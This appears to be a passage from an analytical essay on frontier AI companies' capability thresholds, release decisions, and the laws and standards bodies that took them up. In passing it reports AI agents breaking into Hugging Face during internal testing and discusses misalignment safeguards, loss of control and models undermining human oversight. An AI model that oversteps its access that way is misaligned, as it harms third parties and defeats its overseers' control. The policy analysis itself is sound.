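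The trial's results also apply to the models of mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the eight-week trial, and the organisers added both for the remaining sessions. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, half a year after the last session. A company can run a multiple-choice test on a new model in a day, and can fit in a two-day writing exercise before most launches. This kind of trial is the proxy that most resembles the feared harm, but it takes so long that companies will usually have replaced the tested models by the time the results are published.

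## How thresholds were built into companies' release decisions

Companies decide whether to release a new model using evidence they can gather in days or weeks, because they cannot wait half a year for a laboratory trial before each launch. Their safety frameworks set out what prompts them to collect this evidence, who assesses it and who makes the final decision.

### What sets off an assessment

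Anthropic first required testing when effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months at the latest. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold rule but replaced the three-month deadline with a trigger based on six months' worth of improvements made after the main training run, such as further training on difficult problems. These improvements can make a model much more capable while adding little compute, so a trigger based on compute alone could miss them.

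The rule now mostly requires reports at regular intervals. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish such an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research.

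OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess a model when they plan to release it. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to offer outside the company. It also reassesses an existing model if it significantly changes the terms of access, for example by publishing the weights. It assesses agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, if they substantially extend what AI can do, even when only OpenAI's staff will use them.

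Under version 3.1 (April 2026), Google DeepMind does a full assessment before a new model's first release outside Google. It runs a lighter check on later versions of the model to see whether they have improved enough to need another full assessment. It can skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if it considers the remaining risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a threshold.

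Rules that apply only when a model is released outside the company leave a gap, because employees may use a powerful model for weeks before customers do. Google DeepMind requires its misuse safeguards only for outside releases because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address misuse by its own staff. Anthropic can start using a model internally between risk reports and explain the decision in the next one. Because that explanation comes after internal use has begun, it can't prevent a bad decision, though it may embarrass the executives who made it.

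### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI has described its procedure in the most detail. Staff first run automated tests on a new model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a tier of dangerous capability. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. OpenAI created this group under its first framework in December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

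The group can conclude that the model has reached High or that it has not, or it can ask for a "deep dive" with expert testers, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. If it concludes that the model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists each way the harm could occur, the protections against it, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.

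The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI said this in the framework, adding that the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and also appoints its chair.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI also changed how safeguards affect a rating. It had previously rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. Fortune (2025) reported that it had also promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI now calls the reruns flawed. That seems right, since a model that refuses a list of test questions may still answer them when someone rephrases them. A model rated High now keeps that rating even with safeguards, and the company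 argues separately that the safeguards are good enough for release.

OpenAI dropped the words "low" and "medium" at the same time, explaining that those levels had played no operational part in the work. The explanation is surprising for "medium", which had marked the limit for release. It suggests that OpenAI included at least some of the original levels just to have a scale.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with release or further development. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing directors. The board and the trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models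 already create the danger.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also helps to propose changes to the policy, makes the judgement calls on how to interpret it, and receives reports of violations. The person who applies the rules therefore has a good deal of influence over what they mean, although the board has to approve changes and staff can report violations to another executive instead.

Google DeepMind leaves the release decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming an office or a person, so outsiders cannot tell from this wording whether researchers, lawyers or product executives have the final say. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, that function must also review a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

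Companies' safety frameworks are often vague about who is responsible for managing risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, had documented a similar role in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors. In other dangerous industries, risk executives and internal auditors are supposed to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. At OpenAI, the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, makes the final decision on releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer.

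### The system card as a form

In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested for each major release, the results for each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead. For a model above the High threshold, it also promises to describe the safeguards. These commitments in effect outline the system card.

OpenAI's documents show the change. When OpenAI described GPT-4 in March 2023, it had no thresholds, and it organised the discussion around twelve areas of risk, most of which had little to do with weapons or hacking. By August 2024, in the card for GPT-4o, it was rating the model in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. In February 2026 it assessed GPT-5.3-Codex under the three categories of the current framework. By then it had removed persuasion from both the framework and the cards. GPT-5.3-Codex is a model for writing software, but its card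 also covers biology because OpenAI tests every frontier model in that area.

Espeland and Stevens would call this commensuration. A reader who knows nothing about virology can compare two cards to see which model first reached High in biology. The form also determines much of the testing before a model exists, because someone has to run the biology tests to fill in the biology section. This may be its most effective feature, since a company that quietly stopped testing for biological weapons would have to explain the missing heading. In 2023, few outsiders would have known what to look for.

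Anthropic has moved part of this material out of its system cards and into a risk report that covers all its public models together. In July 2026, it said it aims to hold these reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than its system cards. It also allowed the reports to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, which a card for a new model can hardly do. Google DeepMind makes no comparable promise to the public in its framework. It aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and it may consider informing other outside organisations.

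### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model needed stronger protections if it did well enough on tests the company had specified in advance. In October 2024 the company reversed the burden of proof by requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If Anthropic could not make that case, the model needed ASL-3 safeguards. If those safeguards were not ready, the company had to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime.

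The company said it reversed its approach because tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The reversal also changed the effect of an ambiguous result, which could once have left a model at the lower level but now tends to move it to the higher one.

In practice, OpenAI also came to assume that a model had reached a threshold when it could not tell. Its framework does not include this among the three possible responses it lists to a Capabilities Report (the model has reached the threshold, it has not, or more research is needed). However, the list gives only examples, and OpenAI bases its findings on judgement about all the evidence. It also commits to starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding.

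Google DeepMind has gone further in one case and written uncertainty into the threshold. A model reaches the company's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Whether a model is at this level therefore depends partly on how good the company's tests are, and the same model might drop below it with better tests.

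Precautionary designation lets a company avoid delaying a launch by months to find out whether novices can grow a virus with the model's help. If the company wrongly assumes that they can, the main downside is some unnecessary filtering. But "High" then covers both models that have reached the threshold and models that nobody has been able to show are below it, and a reader who sees only the label cannot tell them apart.

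In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. As a precaution, the company added classifiers to block weapons-related answers and tightened the security of the model's weights. It released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the older, weaker standard.

Anthropic had published its plans for these protections in October 2024, seven months before it first used them. It planned to screen questions and answers in real time, analyse them more thoroughly afterwards, and respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving answers it should refuse. To protect the weights, it planned to require several people to authorise access and to plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder. The plans were non-binding, and Anthropic made them before any of its models had reached the threshold they were meant for.

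On 14 May, however, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers covered by the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It added that the few employees capable of stealing the weights hardly affected the risk. The argument is reasonable, but the timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic could not have met the old standard.

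Two months later, OpenAI made its first precautionary designation in biology. It treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still released the product, with a classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a second model to check whether the answers were dangerous.

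By the end of 2025 OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk and was training them to respond safely to harmful requests, according to a brief Bloomberg item from December (Coulton, 2025). In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, though the company again lacked definitive evidence. OpenAI offered the model to paying ChatGPT users at once but delayed full access for developers, and it reserved some advanced security work for users it had vetted.

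The High tier in cybersecurity has a requirement that the one in biology lacks. A model that is good at hacking might get around its developer's controls, so OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses such a model internally on a large scale. However, its description of this risk refers to hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The wording supports both a strict reading, in which every model at High in cybersecurity needs the extra safeguards, and a lenient one, in which only a highly autonomous model does. A company could therefore be in full compliance with its framework under the lenient reading but in breach of it under the strict one.

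GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI announced this on 7 August 2026, citing cybersecurity, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. Its April 2025 framework required it to halt further development at this tier until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any when it set that rule, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached the tier. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, by which time Astra had already come close to the threshold.

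OpenAI did stop some work that summer. It paused internal activity with Astra that fell short of its stricter controls. For two weeks, it suspended the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Whether these pauses were the halt that the framework calls for depends on what counts as development and when OpenAI had specified an adequate standard, both of which OpenAI decides.

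### Changed decisions or new labels?

Each of these designations was the company's first at that tier in that field, which makes them better evidence than later ones of whether a threshold can make a company do something expensive. OpenAI expects that most releases will need few new safeguards, because it can reuse existing ones. Later designations may be sincere, but once a company has paid for its classifiers, treating the next model as High costs it very little.

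Anthropic believes that thresholds do have this power. It lists the "forcing function" among its policy's past successes, meaning that a public commitment made teams build protections they would otherwise have put off. The plans from October 2024 support this, as does the difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which is probably the best evidence from the four cases. Anthropic released both models on the same day, facing the same competitors and the same public, and gave them different protections after reaching different conclusions about one threshold. A company without a framework might also have guarded its strongest model most carefully, but it would have had less reason to protect these two models differently or to make the protections so specific to weapons.

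Astra is weaker evidence, despite the larger disruption, because the Hugging Face breach called for much the same measures.

One reason for scepticism is that all four models were released. The designations affected who could use a model, for what and behind which filters, and in Astra's case perhaps when, but no company withheld its model because it found its safeguards inadequate. This may be because the frameworks allow release once the safeguards are good enough, and a company that prepares early will usually have them ready. It may also be because executives decided to release the model and then asked what the framework required of them. Readers cannot tell from published documents which explanation is right, because in both cases the card would contain a threshold finding, a list of safeguards and a decision to go ahead.

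Critics have focused on the thresholds' vague wording. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects complaints that companies define their thresholds too loosely for them to work as triggers. For instance, observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI's first framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. The British government had recommended thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them.

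Precautionary designation partly answers this complaint. Vague wording helps a company that acts only on proof that a model has reached a threshold, because such proof is hard to get, but it works against a company that must rule the threshold out. People who disagree about whether Opus 4 could significantly help a science graduate might still agree that nobody had shown it couldn't. But the company still has some discretion, because it also judges whether it has ruled a threshold out, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4 on mixed results.

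Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' written frameworks but did not grade their conduct. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They found that the frameworks leave companies discretion throughout. Most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their most important actions, including pausing development. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks work better as tools for companies to develop their own risk management than as a means for outsiders to hold them to account.

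Companies can also relax their requirements in response to competition. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if OpenAI says so publicly, and if it stays more protective than the rival. Fortune described the framework less cautiously, as opening the way for OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind has no such list of conditions, but counts the weaker safeguards of other public models among the reasons why a release might add little risk.

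Few lapses have been documented, and most of them come from Anthropic's own review of its first year under the policy. Besides the late tests and weak elicitation, the company found that it had replaced the tasks in its autonomy evaluation with ones it believed were better, without making the policy amendment that was arguably required. This looks more like testers changing their methods before the policy was updated than like decoupling for show. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its policies more flexible. More flexible policies make later compliance harder to assess, because a company will break flexible rules less often even if its behavior doesn't change.

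In February 2026, Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy and gave up its original commitment to pause, which strengthened this suspicion. In the newsletter article *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, but still expected the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

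That seems closer to the evidence than the idea that thresholds are only for show, since staff built the classifiers and some users lost access to some answers. It remains doubtful whether a threshold can stop a release that a company badly wants, and Anthropic's own checks will not settle it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has kept its main procedural commitments, but the review excludes substantive outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that the right two people approved a risk report on time without asking whether any finding in it could have led them to refuse.

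## How thresholds spread to other companies and into law

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, although nobody had shown that a threshold could stop a release. Organisations often copy unproven practices. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, gives sociologists' standard explanation of why organisations in the same field become alike even when the similarity doesn't make them work any better. Organisations give in to pressure from governments and others they depend on. They imitate organisations that seem successful, especially when nobody understands the technology well. They also hire people with the same training and professional contacts, who bring the same idea of good practice to each employer.

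Pressure, imitation and shared professional norms should each leave different evidence. If companies acted under official pressure, their frameworks should appear close to official deadlines and use the officials' categories. If they imitated each other, their frameworks should share terms, including some that had worked poorly for the company that first used them. If shared professional norms spread the thresholds, the same people should have worked in companies, in standards bodies and on drafting laws.

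### From three frameworks to twelve

The first companies to copy the idea did so openly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, credits other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encourages the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. Anthropic wanted other companies to copy it, a strategy its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top" in a statement reproduced by thezvi. He means that a company that builds powerful AI responsibly while staying at the frontier can raise the standard for everyone else.

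Governments added pressure in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. They faced no penalty under the commitments for breaking the promise. METR had three policies to compare in August 2024 and twelve by December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so at most nine of the twenty signatories published because of the promise. One of the nine, Meta, published its framework a week before the Paris summit.

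The Seoul text left companies free to define a threshold by a model's abilities, by an estimate of risk or in other ways, and most chose abilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, explains the reasoning. Thresholds based on the computing used in training are easy to measure, but they miss dangerous small models and catch large ones that are not dangerous. The Forum considers risk thresholds impractical for now because, as Koessler and colleagues also argue, the estimates are too unreliable. It calls capability thresholds an effective compromise. It also describes a variant in which Meta starts from an intolerable outcome and assesses whether a model could uniquely enable someone to bring it about.

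The brief is a good example of how a professional norm forms. Experts from the member companies wrote down what those companies were already doing and argued for it. Another company can now adopt capability thresholds as the accepted method without having to justify them again.

The companies agree most about biology. According to METR's summaries of the twelve policies, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, at least ten cover cyberattack, six cover the automation of AI research, and two cover manipulation. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, is the clearest exception, as its framework is about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Three of the companies (Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA) have no capability thresholds in METR's sense.

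Where companies do have a biological threshold, they tend to describe much the same person. The wording below comes from the 2025 versions of their policies:

| Company | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon |
| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
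| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Microsoft (High) | Someone of medium skill, such as a science education | Develop and deliver a known threat |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | Develop a biological weapon |
| Magic | A non-expert | Synthesise a viable pandemic agent |

Companies could reach this agreement without copying one another. If several consult the same few biosecurity experts about the same danger, they may all get the same answer, and it may be correct. The labels are better evidence of copying. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels and Amazon has Critical Capability Thresholds. Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical, the same four words OpenAI used in its first framework. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and may have had its own reasons to match. OpenAI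 dropped two of the four levels as useless in April 2025, only about two months after Microsoft adopted them.

The shared vocabulary also makes the frameworks look easier to compare than they are. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, while Anthropic used the tools of 2023 when it tested Opus 4. The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold and fall below another's. The tier names also mean different things at different companies. Microsoft counts significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled attacker as Critical, while OpenAI counts meaningful help for novices as High.

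### What the laws fix and what they leave open

The European Union (EU) comes closest to fixing the categories. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", and companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Signatories must also look for other risks. According to the text that METR quotes, they must define measurable capability tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to add another.

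The Code also requires signatories to base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The company still writes the tiers and judges what is acceptable. It may also revise its framework without permission, but it must reassess the framework at least once a year, record in a changelog how and why it has changed, and give the unredacted new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

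California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the company. It requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and comply with their own framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set those thresholds, but it defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways. These include a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

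A company in California must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, so a company can lawfully weaken a threshold as long as it does this. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

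New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law closely after amendments negotiated by the governor. It too requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, and to explain material changes publicly. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has followed with SB 315. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's SB 53, which lets companies design their own practices and empowers government to check their claims. If SB 315 follows SB 53 in its details, it also leaves the thresholds to the companies.

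This pressure is odd because the companies had invented the practice before governments required it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that the law requires what responsible developers were already doing, so they cannot quietly abandon it when competition intensifies. Amodei adds that Anthropic played a key role in the bill and wanted a stronger one. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, but by August 2026 it was arguing that the law should go further. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might want both to prevent a catastrophe and to hinder its competitors. Pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense therefore explains little about the first three companies but more about the ones that followed.

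An explanation based on professional networks fits the legal history better. The requirement to describe thresholds entered SB 53 late, and a California State Assembly committee's analysis presents it as one of several amendments taken from an expert working group's report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that group, also co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, which advises California on carrying out the law, and he is now at Anthropic. Another co-author is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, and a member of the paper's advisory group is at OpenAI. None of this is improper, since few people know the subject, but it means that many of the people who might question the basic form of a framework have spent years working within it.

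The federal government may still replace the state laws. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a national framework similar to SB 315 that would override state laws on the same risks, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. By the beginning of August, the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, from September, found that the administration had not published it. Outsiders therefore didn't know which standards the administration asked companies to meet, or whether those included thresholds.

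### One framework for the law and another for the company

SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company choose which document counts as that framework. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers for each risk. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic says it may go beyond the law or differ from it.

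The legal document covers at least one danger, cyberattack, that is not among the current voluntary policy's four thresholds. But separating the two documents also limits what the law protects. When Anthropic gave up its original commitment to pause in February 2026, it changed the voluntary policy, not the document it had designated for SB 53. Anthropic made the change publicly and gave reasons. Still, a reader of its endorsement might have expected the law to preserve that kind of commitment.

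Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, has criticised the arrangement. According to thezvi's summary, he called Anthropic the first company to create a weaker alternative framework and said the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company. That would be a serious gap. As Stelling and colleagues point out, SB 53 requires frameworks to cover internal deployment, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. By thezvi's account, Amodei defended the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a good reason to keep a particular test out of a legal document, since the test may be obsolete in six months, but it is a weaker reason to avoid firm commitments about internal use, because companies will keep using their models internally.

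OpenAI did the same in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The document has the same title as Microsoft's. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

For biology, the new document changes little except the labels. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the old definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. The document also adds loss of control as a category with its own tiers. OpenAI's definition includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. That list comes from SB 53, so legal pressure clearly shaped the category.

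OpenAI also had to cover harmful manipulation again. It had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but the EU Code requires signatories to assess manipulation, so the new document has a section on it, though without tiers. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may be right, and the full framework supplied to the EU may say more. Judging by the public version, though, the law has so far produced only a section on a danger that OpenAI doubts it can usefully test for in advance. Meyer and Rowan would have expected this from an organisation that designs its formal structure to satisfy outsiders.

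### The complaints against OpenAI

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and so the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put in place the misalignment safeguards that go with a High rating in cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

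OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown any. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the model's system card. Calvin, who had read the documents, didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release. It also doubted OpenAI's claim about the model's autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

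The wording probably matters less than the burden of proof. OpenAI had given the model its cybersecurity rating as a precaution. For autonomy, it relied on its own experts' judgement and the model's failure to show the ability in proxy tests, while admitting that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the safeguards. SB 53 doesn't say which standard a company must use, so OpenAI could apply different standards to the two without clearly breaking the law.

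A second complaint followed in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. By then the company had promised, in its new legal framework, to assess each model in four categories and assign it a tier from one to three. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for Astra or for the two GPT-5.6 releases before it. OpenAI had instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company again said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

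This complaint looks stronger to an outsider because seeing that a system card lacks a tier requires no interpretation. OpenAI could answer that it had promised to assign tiers, not to print them in system cards. If it did assign them, it could presumably show them to the attorney general. If it didn't, its staff did not use the legal framework that the company had published.

No public ruling on either complaint has emerged. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the attack on Hugging Face. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as saying that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'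 Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state brought two claims, one under its Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, and wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. A spokesperson for OpenAI objected in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major developer has found.

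Bonta's two claims rely on law much older than SB 53, and neither depends on a capability threshold. He may have chosen them for that reason, since a company can cause harm while following its framework, and proving a breach requires first agreeing on what the framework says.

### Grading the frameworks

Outsiders have also begun to mark frameworks like exam papers. Stelling and colleagues gave each company a percentage on every one of their weighted criteria, with supporting quotations, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. That makes 780 separate marks. Cohere came last with 8%, against Anthropic's 34%. Taking the best mark that any company received on each criterion gives what the study calls the peer ceiling, which is 54% overall:

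| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues expect grades to encourage improvement. They cite research showing that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A high mark for one company also makes it harder for another to claim that a commitment is impractical.

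The same mechanism would make frameworks more alike. The study lists the elements each framework lacks, and for an executive who wants to raise a company's 18%, the easiest way to add one is to adapt the paragraph from whichever competitor scored best. Because the ceiling consists only of existing company practices, a company that reached it would have assembled its framework from the best parts of its rivals' frameworks. It would get no credit for a method that the criteria had not anticipated. Law schools behaved similarly once a magazine ranked them.

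A company may also earn marks just by writing a commitment down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that documents may not reflect practice. Marks for governance are the easiest to raise this way, because other industries have already worked out what a risk committee or an audit function should look like. Analysing the risks of AI is harder to fake and harder to do, which may explain why even the best marks there are low.

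It is too early to know how strongly the study's scores influence companies, but the first piece of evidence counts against such an influence. The study's criteria reward commitments to pause when safeguards fall short. Two months after its publication, Anthropic, the highest-scoring company at 34%, gave up its original pause commitment, so other considerations evidently mattered more to it than its score.

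Organizations that grade AI companies can also judge them by legal standards they never accepted. The Future of Life Institute compares eight companies with the measures in the EU Code. The companies include Meta, which refused to sign the Code, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

### The planned industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set a common standard through a new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the plan on 15 September. The body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hoped to launch it by early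 2027 without government oversight.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a partnership with the government. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's fuller Chinese-language account of the same reporting, the White House drafted an order to create one but stalled after the heads of Meta and NVIDIA objected publicly. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

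SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how companies should meet their existing safety commitments. Spelling this out could reduce the discretion companies have under their present frameworks. If three companies had to agree on what "significantly help" means, the same model could no longer be over the threshold at one and under it at another. Changing the threshold later would also be harder, because each company would need the others' consent.

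The possible scientific advisers to the body include Beth Barnes, whose team tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, where that team began. Both know the subject about as well as anyone, and appointing them would make the common standard more likely to resemble the thresholds METR proposed in 2023. Some of the people under discussion had not yet heard from the organisers.

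Membership is still undecided. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out of the first round of assessments, but SAFA could bring them in later if their models met capability benchmarks that SAFA itself would set. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta could therefore be measured against thresholds that three of its competitors wrote.

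## What thresholds cause to be measured, and what they leave out

*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990, on a scale the schools did not write. In *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) studied how the ranking affected the schools, mainly by interviewing deans, admissions officers, other administrators and professors. Because the magazine ranked every accredited school, they had no unranked group for comparison and had to infer the ranking's influence from what people said they now did differently, and why.

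Law schools tried to improve their rankings in ways that did not necessarily make anyone a better lawyer. They moved money into scholarships for applicants with high admission-test scores, because the magazine counted those scores, and printed glossy brochures for the academics who voted in its reputation survey. Careers offices had less time to advise students because they were tracking down graduates who had not reported a job. Some schools gamed the formula, for instance by steering weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose test scores the magazine did not count at the time.

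Espeland and Sauder attribute the changes to two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a ranking and make it truer. Reputation surveys made up 40% of a school's score, but respondents knew little about most schools and tended to rely on earlier rankings. A school that had slipped a few places for no good reason could then lose applicants and reputation, and deserve its lower place a year later. The other is commensuration. Once a school had a number, anyone could quickly compare it with every other school, and people paid less attention to what the number left out, such as a tradition of training lawyers for a poor region.

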